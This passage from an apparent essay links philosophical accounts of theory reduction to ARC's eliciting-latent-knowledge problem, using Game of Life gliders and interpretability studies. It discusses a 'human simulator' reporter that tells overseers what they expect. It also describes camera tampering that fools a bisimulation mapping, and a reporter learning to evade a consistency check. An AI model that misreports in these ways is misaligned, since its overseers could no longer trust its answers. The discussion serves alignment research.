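Rosaler sets a margin and asks whether two models meet it. Bickle wanted to place whole theories on his range from smooth to bumpy reductions, so he asks how large a margin the theories need. He borrowed his tools from the structuralists, the philosophers whose view of theories as sets of mathematical structures he had adopted.

Structuralists distinguish a theory's potential models, which are structures of the right type, from its actual models, which also obey its laws. A potential model of relativistic mechanics could be any assignment of masses, speeds and momenta to some bodies, but it is an actual model only if every momentum equals $\gamma m v$. In Bickle's version, the image $T_R^*$ is the set of potential models of $T_B$ that meet the limiting assumptions needed to reproduce the old theory's results. For Newtonian momentum, these are the assignments in which every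 momentum equals $mv$. Such an assignment is not an actual model of relativity unless all the bodies are at rest.

A blur is a set of pairs of structures that count as nearly the same, and it closes the gap by linking them. One blur might pair any two assignments with the same masses and speeds and with momenta that differ by at most 0.51%. It would link every member of the image in which nothing moves faster than a tenth of light speed to an actual model of relativity. Bickle proposes that the smoother a reduction is, the smaller the blur it needs. In his 1998 book he constructs the blurs for van der Waals' corrections to the gas law. For the compressed carbon dioxide discussed earlier, such a blur would have to cover a pressure gap of about 11%.

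We can therefore calculate the amount of correction from the theories and the image without picking a margin in advance, but we still have to pick a domain. Without a cap on speed, no finite percentage margin is large enough for momentum, because $\gamma$ grows without limit as a body approaches the speed of light.

Bickle's way of measuring the size of a blur is less convincing. He counts the pairs in it, which works for finite sets. When quantities vary continuously, a 1% blur and a 10% blur contain equally many pairs, in the sense in which mathematicians compare infinite sets. We can still say that the 10% blur includes the 1% blur, but then we are measuring size by the percentage instead of by counting pairs. Errors in different quantities, even as percentages, don't share a scale either. An 11% error in the pressure of a gas is neither larger nor smaller than an error of a tenth of a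 degree in the direction of Mars, so blurs alone can't rank gas laws and planetary orbits together. Someone has to judge how much each error matters.

### Choosing what to compare

Anyone who uses such a measure has to decide which differences count. Rosaler describes a low-level path that oscillates rapidly around the path predicted by the high-level model. Suppose it swings by a millimetre to either side a thousand times a second. The position never differs by more than a millimetre, but the velocity differs by up to 6 metres per second, so whether the models agree closely depends on which of the two we compare.

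The same choice arises for whole theories. *The Classical Limit of Teleparallel Gravity* (2024) discusses the philosopher Samuel Fletcher's account of how Newtonian physics emerges from general relativity. Fletcher puts a topology on the collection of all models of spacetime, which specifies when a sequence of models approaches another model. Whether relativistic models approach a Newtonian one depends on the topology, and the choice of topology needs its own justification.

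Small errors can also build up when one reduction follows another. Rosaler shows that if model 1 reduces to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, we can usually compose the two bridge maps and reduce model 1 to model 3 directly. The combined reduction is guaranteed only for the shorter of the times over which the two separate reductions hold, and only for states that satisfy both sets of restrictions. There may be no such states. For example, one route from relativistic quantum mechanics to Newton's mechanics requires waves that are both slow and narrow, but quantum mechanics gives narrow waves a wide spread of momentum. An electron confined to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ metres has a momentum spread of about $mc$, which is far too large for it to count as slow.

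Ten links that are each accurate to 1% guarantee an overall accuracy of only about 10%. Rosaler's use of the real system as a standard suggests a way to keep errors from adding up across links. If the model at the top of the chain and the mapped model at the bottom both stay within $\delta$ of what the particle really does, they stay within $2\delta$ of each other, however many links lie between them. But somebody has to check both models against the particle. Engineers who translated a predictor's variables into atoms, the atoms into crystals and the crystals into diamonds, without ever opening the vault, would have only the first guarantee, which weakens with each link.

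A margin also doesn't pick out a unique counterpart for the old concept. For the probe, we could have mapped the relativistic state to mass times velocity instead of to relativistic momentum. After an hour the two candidates differ by seven parts in a billion, so either could serve as Newton's momentum. Rosaler says that a bridge map has a small "halo" of non-uniqueness, made up of all the maps that agree within the margin. Inside the domain it doesn't matter which one we use, but at 0.866 of light speed relativistic momentum is twice mass times velocity. Two machine variables for "diamond" could likewise agree inside the domain and differ widely outside it.

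### The same predictions from different concepts

These numbers are not evidence against Feyerabend's objection that "mass" changed its meaning. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made a similar argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Newtonian mass is conserved, while relativity allows mass and energy to be converted into each other. Even at rest, a helium nucleus weighs about 0.75% less than the two protons and two neutrons that make it up. Kuhn accepted that physicists can measure the two masses in the same way at low speeds, but denied that they were the same concept.

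We can answer part of this objection by excluding nuclear reactions as well. In chemical reactions the change in mass is less than one part in a billion, so a chemist can treat mass as conserved. This restores the agreement in predictions, but it doesn't address Kuhn's point about the concepts.

Two theories can differ in their concepts even when the predictive error between them is zero. The classical limit of general relativity is Newton–Cartan theory, a later reformulation of Newton's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, the planets move under a gravitational force. Newton–Cartan theory has no such force, and the planets follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime, although space itself is flat. The two theories predict exactly the same motions for the solar system, so no measure of predictive error could distinguish them. But only Newton's theory gives a value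 for how strongly the Sun pulls on the Earth, because Newton–Cartan theory has no such pull.

Fletcher's work offers a partial answer to Kuhn. He treats the classical and relativistic models as instances of one more general "frame theory", which displays what they have in common. The rule for adding speeds along a line gives a simple illustration:

$$w = \frac{u + v}{1 + \kappa u v} .$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is Newton's rule, and with $\kappa = 1/c^2$ it is Einstein's. The two theories then look more like one theory with different values of $\kappa$ than like separate languages. This shows that their concepts are related, but not that they are the same, and the method can't help until somebody finds the general theory.

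The structuralists treat concepts separately from error. Bickle adopts a condition from C. U. Moulines, who required a reduction to link the kinds of things in one theory to the kinds in the other. Bickle concludes that the particles of Newton's mechanics survive the reduction, because they correspond to particles in relativity. Separate points of space and moments of time do not survive, because relativity has only points of spacetime. His argument doesn't use blurs, and its conclusion is the same for a probe moving at 10 km/s as for one near the speed of light.

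### Accurate for the wrong reason

In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest near the centre of the planets' motions. In his model, Mars moves around a circle called an epicycle, whose centre moves around another circle about one and a half times as large. The model was good enough for astronomers to use it for well over a thousand years, even though planets don't actually move on epicycles.

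Testing a theory on more quantities can reveal errors that testing it on one would miss. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon predicts its direction to within about a degree, but it has the Moon's distance vary between about 34 and 64 Earth radii. If that were right, the Moon would sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, but its apparent width varies by only about a seventh.

A measure of closeness can also prompt someone to ask why the false theory works. The direction from the Earth to Mars depends on the motions of both planets. Ptolemy's larger circle roughly corresponds to Mars's orbit around the Sun, and the epicycle corresponds to the Earth's. We can therefore define a bridge map from Newtonian states to Ptolemaic ones that gets directions right within a generous margin. The map pairs the epicycle with a real motion, but it is the observer's motion rather than Mars's. The human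 simulator makes the same kind of substitution when its variable for "diamond" turns out to describe the person watching the camera.

Once people have fixed the quantity, the bound, the starting states and the time, they can use a measure to check whether an old description is accurate enough for a given use, and where it stops being so. They can also use it to rank two candidate counterparts for the same word, if they score both on the same quantities. The measure doesn't determine which quantities to score. Neither a good score nor continued use of the old theory shows that the word names anything. Gutschmidt (2014) observes that a theory may be eliminated in principle but remain in use for practical reasons, as Ptolemy's geometry does when a sailor treats the sky as a sphere turning around the ship.

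## Applying the template to a predictor

The philosophers compared theories that people had written down, whereas a predictor's theory of the world is spread over its internal variables. We can still turn their scheme into a procedure for building a reporter:

1. Write down the part of the human model that the question depends on. For "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", this includes the belief that a stone stays put unless something moves it. This is $T_R$.
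2. Search for functions of the predictor's variables that could stand in for the human terms. Together they make up a bridge map.
3. Work out which laws those functions obey in the predictor's model, $T_B$. These laws are the image, $T_R^*$.
4. Compare the image with $T_R$, and record how large the error is and under what conditions it stays within a stated margin.
5. Answer in human words where the match holds. Elsewhere, state what differs.

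The direct translator answers questions with a known bridge map, so it skips steps 3 and 4. All five steps are easy to follow in a world with simple rules.

### Gliders on a grid

Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours, counting diagonals, stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

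Christiano and colleagues use the game as a more precise version of their vault example. Their predictor has learned the rules. The people don't know them, and see only how many live cells there are in each 1,000-by-1,000 area. They explain these counts with objects. Some kinds have a characteristic size and way of moving, and two catch-all kinds, "Active" and "Stable", cover whatever is left. One object has five cells and moves diagonally, and players of the game call it a glider. Here is one of its forms, with O for a live cell:

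```
. O .
. . O
O O O
```

If we apply the rules four times, the same shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The glider passes through three other forms in between. It can head in any of four directions, which makes 16 patterns, and each fits in a 3×3 box.

$T_R$ is the human belief that gliders persist and move one cell diagonally every four steps, and $T_B$ is the cell rules. The bridge map is the list of 16 patterns, so a glider is present wherever a 3×3 box matches one of them. A reporter doesn't need to store the list, because it can get the four forms from any one pattern by applying the rules, then rotate them to get the four directions.

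$T_R$ is false as stated, because gliders can collide with other live cells. We can correct it to $T_R^*$ because a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. The glider's next form must lie within the 5×5 square around its box, and what happens in that square depends only on the 7×7 square around it. If every other cell in the 7×7 square is dead, the next step goes exactly as it would in empty space. So the cell rules strictly entail $T_R^*$, which says that a glider persists and moves one cell diagonally every four steps, provided that at each step the 7×7 square around it contains no other live cell.

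In physics, the error usually grows gradually as we leave a law's domain of validity. Here the error is exactly zero while the condition holds, but the law can fail completely when it doesn't. Step 4 is therefore to find out how often the condition holds. Suppose that one cell in a thousand is alive, independently of the others. On a trip of 25 cells, the 7×7 square sweeps over about 400 cells, which are all dead about two thirds of the time. In a fresh random grid with one cell in ten alive, the 40 cells around a matching pattern are all dead only about 1.5% of the time, so most of the "gliders" that the list finds there aren't guaranteed to survive even one step.

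### Before and during a collision

A block is a 2×2 square of live cells that never changes if nothing disturbs it. If a block sits below and to the right of the glider drawn above, with one empty row and one empty column between them, its corner is already inside the 7×7 square, so $T_R^*$ no longer guarantees anything. The glider takes two more steps as if the block were not there. At step 3 the two merge into a patch of eleven live cells, which shrinks to six and then three. At step 6 the grid is empty.

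| Moment | Is there a glider here? | Where will it be in four steps? |
|---|---|---|
| In open space | Yes | One cell down and one to the right |
| Step 2, one empty column from the block | Yes, but it is about to break up | Nowhere, since it will be gone at the next step |
| Step 3, eleven live cells | No, there is an Active patch | There is no glider, and the patch will die out in three steps |
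| Step 6 | No, the area is empty | There is no glider |

A bare "Yes" at step 2 would be true, but people who hear it will expect the glider to keep moving, because they believe gliders do. The reporter should therefore add the warning without being asked.

At step 3, all five cells that an undisturbed glider would occupy are alive, but so is a sixth cell in the same box. The bridge map's list therefore has to specify which cells must be dead as well as which must be alive. Otherwise, the reporter would still output "Yes". Someone who had tested the list only in open space might never notice the omission.

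The reporter doesn't need a new word for the collision, because colliding objects become Active in the human model. People can't predict what an Active patch will do, but a reporter can by applying the bridge map to the predictor's future grids. If the predictor is uncertain about the grid, the translator that Christiano and colleagues describe adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the pattern appears at the given place and time.

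### Where the list of patterns comes from

So far somebody has supplied the 16 patterns. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers how to find them by looking inside a model. In its example, scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, each detecting whether its cell is alive. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, B would fire 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01%. They suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it is made of. They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and the model happens to work by filling a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and applying the rules of the Game of Life.

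ARC proposes searching the model for the reason behind the correlation. Four of the 16 glider patterns head from A towards B, and each has five live cells, so one of them appears at a given spot with a probability of about $4 \times 0.1^5$, or 0.004%. If nothing gets in its way, it sets off both sensors 100 steps apart. This estimate is below the observed rate, partly because gliders also form later, but it is 40 times the rate expected by chance.

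The first part of the explanation, that the five cells appear, is the bridge map. The second part, that nothing gets in the way, is the added condition of $T_R^*$. Steps 2 and 3 of the procedure can therefore be a single search. To decide whether a glider caused a particular pair of firings, the scientists check whether both parts were true in that case.

This test gives different results from the list of patterns in some cases:

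- One glider sets off A and a different one sets off B. ARC's test says that no glider caused the pair. The list finds a glider at each sensor, and it can't tell whether they are the same one.
- A glider passes A and hits debris, but a new glider forms nearby and carries on to B. ARC again wants the answer to be no.
- A glider gun, a larger pattern that emits gliders, produces the one that passes both sensors. People would call it a glider, and the list finds it at once. But ARC's explanation included the claim that gliders form at random at the start, so the test may reject it as an anomaly. ARC hopes to fix this by pointing to the latest common cause of the two firings, but is not sure that this will work.

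The human belief that gliders persist requires a way to tell whether a glider is the same one as before. The list alone doesn't provide one, and an explanation drawn from training scenes may include too much about how gliders usually form.

### Reduction by brute force

With unlimited computing power, we might not need clues like these. We could write ordinary human physics as a formal theory, check that it is true enough in normal conditions, and then prove that the predictor's model reduces to it in those conditions. Physicists have done a reduction like this by hand, deriving Newton's mechanics from general relativity. The proof would show which of the predictor's quantities corresponds to which human one, so we wouldn't have to train a reporter on labels and hope that it generalises.

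This plan requires one canonical way to match the two models. The argument that one exists is that human physics wouldn't be about anything in particular if several equally good mappings gave different pictures of reality.

That seems too strong, since rival mappings can agree wherever people have used the old theory, as the two candidates for Newton's momentum do at low speeds. In the Game of Life, a glider's location could be the centre of its box or the average position of its live cells. Both move one cell diagonally every four steps, so $T_R$ doesn't distinguish between them. This ambiguity is harmless because the two positions are less than half a cell apart in each direction, and the word "glider" still refers to something. But it shows that a proof of reduction can leave the choice of mapping open. How open depends on how much the human theory contains and over what range it has to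 hold.

The plan also has trouble when a predictor mixes high-level and low-level variables. For speed, a predictor might treat a glider in open space as a single moving object and simulate cells only near a collision. The list of 16 patterns would then match nothing in open space, because the predictor has no cells there. The bridge map would need a second clause for the moving object and a rule for switching between the two clauses.

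A predictor may use several models of physics at once, perhaps one for falling stones and another for circuits, and these models may disagree where they overlap. If they do, we would have contradictory versions of $T_B$ and couldn't combine them in a proof.

A predictor might also rely on heuristics instead of laws. Suppose it has learned only that sensor B tends to fire 100 steps after sensor A, and it represents nothing in between. Then nothing in the model represents a glider, so no proof can identify one. The reporter should answer that the predictor doesn't represent whatever connects the two sensors. On the view of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues work with, the predictor doesn't know about gliders, so this answer doesn't fail to report what it knows.

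Nobody knows how serious these problems are. A better definition of reduction might handle mixed levels, but it is hard to see how any definition could supply laws that the predictor doesn't use.

### Carrying a goal to a new model

Peter de Blanc described a version of this problem in 2011, before there were reporters. He considered an artificial agent that defines its goal in terms of its model of the world and then replaces the model. If the goal is to have many gliders and the new model contains only cells, the agent no longer has a defined goal. Christiano and colleagues know of no earlier account of the problem.

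They describe de Blanc's solution as based on bisimulation, an idea from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair up their states so that paired states look the same from outside and, whatever input both receive, go on to states that are also paired. If $f$ takes each state $s$ of the new model to a state of the old one, and $a$ is an action, the requirement on how states change is

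$$f(\text{new}(s,a)) = \text{old}(f(s),a).$$

The agent can then value each new state as much as the old state that $f$ assigns to it. Rosaler's condition for reduction is the same, except that it leaves out actions and allows a margin of error. In open space, the list of patterns gives a suitable $f$, which turns a grid of cells into a list of gliders and their positions.

When the old model is wrong, no $f$ will meet the condition exactly. We then have to look for the closest match and decide which mismatches matter most. We faced the same choice when measuring how close two theories are.

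A worse problem is that a perfect match may be the wrong one. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. Christiano and colleagues point out that bisimulation favours mapping this state to the ordinary one in which the diamond is on the pedestal. Under that mapping, everything the human model predicts about an undisturbed diamond will match the camera footage. If $f$ mapped the state to "the diamond is gone and the camera is rigged", the match would probably be worse, because the predictions would depend on people's rougher ideas about rigged cameras.

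Our procedure has the same weakness if step 4 picks the bridge map with the smallest error. A map that turns every strange scene into a normal one makes human beliefs look very accurate. In the collision above, such a map would have to keep reporting a glider after the grid was empty, and $f$ can't do that, because an empty grid looks the same whether or not a glider was ever there. But a rigged camera leaves a false picture for $f$ to work with. Christiano and colleagues add that this objection probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc, who did not claim to have a method that works in the worst case.

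### Clean and messy mismatches

The Game of Life is an easy example because the predictor's model is a short list of exact rules at a lower level than the human one. Christiano and colleagues treat deep differences in how humans and an AI model the physical world as the paradigm of ontology mismatch. For example, people might think in rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in atoms, or use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses strings. They find these cases useful to think about but don't expect them to be common. They also expect them to be relatively easy, since scientists are good at tracking how new structures implement old ones, and training a reporter to find the translation should be relatively easy.

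The AI's description can also be less detailed than the human one, which reverses the philosophers' cases. For example, an AI might make long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any one person believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues think such principles could still be translated into predictions about individuals. But the AI would also be good at predicting what individuals say, so training might easily produce a reporter that repeats what people would say.

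Their main worry is about mismatches other than differences of level. A model might mix rules of thumb about how to think into its beliefs about the world, represent familiar structures in two ways at once, or reason directly from a messy set of correlations with no hierarchy. They admit they lack the language to describe such models well, and also find the optimistic view plausible, that AI models mostly use human-like concepts.

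Step 3 is the hardest for a messy predictor, because we can't derive laws from a theory that nobody can write down. Instead, we can run the predictor on many scenes, apply the bridge map to its variables, and check whether the results obey the human laws. This measures the error, and Rosaler's condition requires only that the error stay small. But the measurement covers only the scenes we ran. The 7×7 condition for gliders, by contrast, holds in every grid because we proved it from the rules. Without a proof, we would have to guess the boundary of the domain from examples, and a powerful planner may well choose actions outside it.

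### What a translation costs

Even when a good bridge map exists, training may not find it. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to compare the information needed by a reporter that translates and one that imitates a person. The translator needs an object's pattern of cells to recognise it, and nine cells are enough for a glider. The imitator needs only the rules of thumb that people use, such as the object's size and how it moves. If the object had a million cells, its pattern would be roughly a hundred thousand times longer, but "it moves diagonally" would be no longer.

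The same holds for computing time. Matching a pattern requires checking every cell, while people watching large objects would presumably use coarser observations. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, for large enough objects, translation can be both longer to describe and slower to run than imitation.

In these cases, penalizing the reporter for being long or slow would push training towards the human simulator, not away from it. The translator does have one advantage, because it can look up what the predictor has already inferred about the scene, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage again. Christiano and colleagues think this might lead training to favour the translator if the training scenes were hard enough to reason about, but they don't know how to guarantee that.

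Philosophers have had little reason to consider how much work a reduction takes, because its length doesn't affect whether it holds. But a reporter has to be trainable with a practical amount of computation. The main objection to the brute-force plan is also that it needs too much computation, since Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only a little more than training the predictor.

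Finding the map is also hard. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that the explanation of a regularity can be much larger than the model it explains. The rules of the game fit in about 200 bits, but some correlation might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. A search limited to explanations smaller than the model would miss the explanation of that correlation.

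ARC replies that gliders explain a noticeable correlation only because they often form by chance in the model's grids. A search that tries as many random cells as the model simulates should therefore find them about as quickly as they appear in the model. This is a good argument for gliders, but it covers only common structures. A machine that imitates a glider to fool the sensors would almost never form by chance. ARC doesn't need to explain such machines, because it plans to flag whatever the usual explanation fails to cover. ARC has neither proved that the search is always feasible nor found a clear counterexample. It also considers a worse possibility, that no efficient method can tell good actions from tampering even with perfect labels. The problem would then be deeper than translation, because in a sense the predictor itself would not represent the difference.

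### Many mappings, the same answers

Suppose a predictor has 100 distinguishable states and people have labelled 60 of them "diamond present" or "diamond absent". There are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, ways to label the other 40, and each gives a bridge map that agrees with all 60 existing labels. More labels reduce this number, but a real predictor has far more states than anyone could label.

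Adding more sentences about diamonds gives only limited help in fixing what "diamond" refers to, because logicians can make any consistent set of sentences true by reinterpreting the words, provided there are enough things for the words to refer to. "Diamond" could refer to eggs, as long as "pedestal", "hard" and the other words changed meaning to match. Similarly, an unlabeled diagram of small bodies circling a large one could show the solar system or an old-fashioned picture of the atom.

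Nagel's demand for independent support rules out many of these mappings. The scientists in ARC's example could find the 16 patterns by explaining one correlation between two sensors. From those patterns they could also work out that gliders can come from four directions, and that a glider that hits a block as described above leaves nothing behind after six steps. They could not learn these facts from an arbitrary map that happened to fit the sensor readings.

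The human simulator isn't an arbitrary map. It reasons as a person would, so its answers tend to be consistent in whatever way people expect. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. One hypothesis is that the predictor and the human are describing the same reality, and that the reporter has matched the right parts of the two models. Consistent answers support this hypothesis if they would be unlikely were it false. But a reporter that simply searches for a consistent story would be likely to give consistent answers either way, so its consistency is weak evidence. Christiano and colleagues can't yet say precisely what a "reason" for consistency is.

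They do describe one check that could separate the two reporters without opening the vault. Suppose repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory looks harmless but tends to corrupt the camera feed. When this happens, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond will appear safe about half the time. People don't understand the trick and give each event a 1% chance, so if they see a diamond, they will consider the two explanations equally likely.

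Over many such scenes, the human simulator will report tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, with no such pattern. People who saw only one scene at a time would find nothing wrong with either reporter, but the lack of overlap across many scenes suggests that the human simulator is inferring its answers from the footage.

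Once engineers train against this check, however, a reporter can learn to adjust its answers until the suspicious pattern disappears. Christiano and colleagues think it may need little computation to do this, using a model only slightly better than the human one. The evidence Nagel cited for the kinetic theory was more reliable in this respect because it came from measurements of viscosity and heat flow, which don't change to match a physicist's expectations.

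## What has been found inside trained networks

Philosophers have debated whether ordinary psychological words name anything in a neural network. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs, just as candles have no phlogiston. They took no position on whether human memory works that way.

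### Two small networks

In everyday talk, a belief has a content, a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, and a belief can affect what a person thinks or does on one occasion but not on another. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to that conclusion, and we expect there to be a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

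They then built Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones. It also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

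The network's 73 connection weights and biases held everything it had learned. Many of them contribute to every answer, and each one contributes to many answers, so no separate part stores "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of that sentence influenced a particular answer.

Network B learned the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and no identifiable part held the extra sentence. Any number of other networks could store "Dogs have fur", and Ramsey and colleagues find nothing that all of them share when described in terms of weights and units. This is an extreme case of multiple realization. They conclude that such networks contain nothing we could identify with a belief. However, they admit that no general test separates elimination from correction,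 and that the verdict is "a judgment call".

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up different everywhere, even after training on identical data. To see what the seventeenth sentence changed, one would have to train Network A further on that sentence alone.

Several critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", for example, its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while a pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing the sentence. A network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions, so one disposition can't be active while another is idle, as is possible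 with Clouseau's beliefs.

Egan (1995) argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a representation may have effects even if it is spread over many units. She compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even though its chemical structure may be of no special interest to a biochemist. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation although it is spread over the network.

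The objection about duration matters less for a reporter than for a theory of human belief. A reporter is usually asked about the scene that the predictor is processing now, so a passing pattern of activity is the right kind of thing to read. Ramsey and colleagues also concede that a network might encode each fact separately in a way nobody has noticed, and that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument.

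### Mine and theirs

In 2023 researchers found something close to this in a network that plays Othello. Players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The network never saw a board and only had to predict the next move, but it almost never proposed an illegal one.

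Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Probes that took a weighted sum of the activations got the state of more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more complicated functions, got less than 2% wrong. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that a weighted sum could not read accurately.

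Later that year Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg used weighted sums on the same kind of network to predict whether a piece was "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) or "theirs" (the other colour), rather than black or white. The predictions were right more than 99% of the time.

A little algebra shows why the first question was harder. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", and let $t$ be $1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. Write $c = 1$ for a black disc and $c = -1$ for a white one. Then

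$$c = m \times t .$$

To write the colour as a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$, we would need fixed numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ such that $c = \alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$. The two cases in which $m$ and $t$ are equal give $\gamma = 1$, and the two in which they differ give $\gamma = -1$, so no such numbers exist. If the network tracks $m$ and $t$, it has enough information to determine the colour, but no weighted sum of the two gives it.

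The human concept "black disc" therefore belongs at the retentive end of Bickle's range, with a bridge law that fits on one line and has no known exceptions. The complexity of a bridge map is separate from the closeness of the match, so a researcher who allowed only weighted sums would have wrongly concluded that the network had no good counterpart for the concept.

The finding also weakens the 1990 argument, at least for facts about the current game. Li and colleagues altered the activations to change one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The network's representation of a single square can therefore be changed while the rest is left alone. The experiment doesn't show that the network stores its permanent knowledge, such as the rules of the game, in separate pieces.

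There is also evidence against the claim that networks with the same knowledge share nothing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and reported that they learned similar board features. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested the claim in a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made a hundred networks from each.

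Their score measures whether the activations of two groups of networks are equally easy to turn into one another by linear maps. It was high for networks that ran the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So networks with different weights can share a measurable property, although here each group of a hundred networks came from one hand-written original rather than from separate training.

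Keyon Vafa and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave Othello networks a little extra training on new tasks that depend on the board. The networks tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When asked to reconstruct a board, they could get discs wrong and still have the legal moves right. This can be true alongside the probing results, because a probe shows that the information is present, while the extra training shows which distinctions the network relies on when it has few examples. The network was under pressure to track only the discs that affected the next move, which matters to anyone interested in one particular disc.

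### Orbits without a force

Another test in the same paper is much closer to the philosophers' cases. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little more to output the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had been using something like Newton's mechanics, it should have learned this easily.

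It didn't. The predicted forces were poor, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best summarised them, they got a law that made no physical sense. The law also changed from one sample of solar systems to another, whereas Newton's has the same form everywhere:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} .$$

This is good evidence that the network predicts orbits without a general concept of force, perhaps by using many rules of limited scope. Astronomers before Newton similarly predicted the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits.

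The result leaves open whether some function of the network's activations equals the force. A reporter that could read the planets' distances and masses from the activations could compute the force with Newton's formula. But the reporter would then be supplying the physics itself. Its answer would be correct for the solar system but would not show what the predictor represents, so the reporter would not benefit from the predictor's skill in cases where Newton's formula is wrong.

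Force is an emergent property in Churchland's sense in this network, as the diamond's ownership is in the vault example, so a reporter should say that the predictor doesn't track it.

### Adding without carrying

A human description of arithmetic only partly fits what Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The company's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the model adds 36 and 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other uses only the final digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

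Together these determine the sum. If the rough pathway narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, then adding the tens. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The model's account is only behaviourally faithful, because it yields the right sum but doesn't match the steps the network took.

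The concepts of "the sum" and "the last digit" in that account have clear counterparts in the network. But "the carried one" has none in the circuit the researchers traced, because no step there produces a one and adds it to the tens. One could still define the carry as whatever is present when the final digits total ten or more, and a probe could surely compute it from the network's activations. That definition would describe the addition problem rather than how the network solves it.

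The model's answer is also how a person would explain adding two numbers. Its training text is full of such explanations, and nothing in its training rewarded it for describing its own pathways. A reporter trained on human answers about arithmetic could also give the human explanation instead of describing the model's pathways, and still get every sum right.

### One word, several features

In these studies, researchers chose a human concept and searched for it in the network. Other researchers first try to list the network's own concepts, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. People then label each feature by reading the text on which it is active. If these features were the concepts the predictor uses, a reporter could look up "diamond" in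 the list.

Which features appear on the list depends on how long it is. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, from 2023, an Anthropic team found one feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When they trained a longer list on the same activations, three features covered base64 text instead of one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, from 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that features can also break down into other features. One for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They found no length at which the list was both complete and free of such compounds.

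This splitting resembles what happened to the concept of the gene. The human concept remains as a group of narrower ones, and a reporter can recover "base64" by joining the three features with "or".

A second problem, absorption, is harder to spot. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models and looked for a feature that meant "this word starts with S". They found one that activated on most such words but not on some, including "short". A feature for the word "short" represented the first letter instead.

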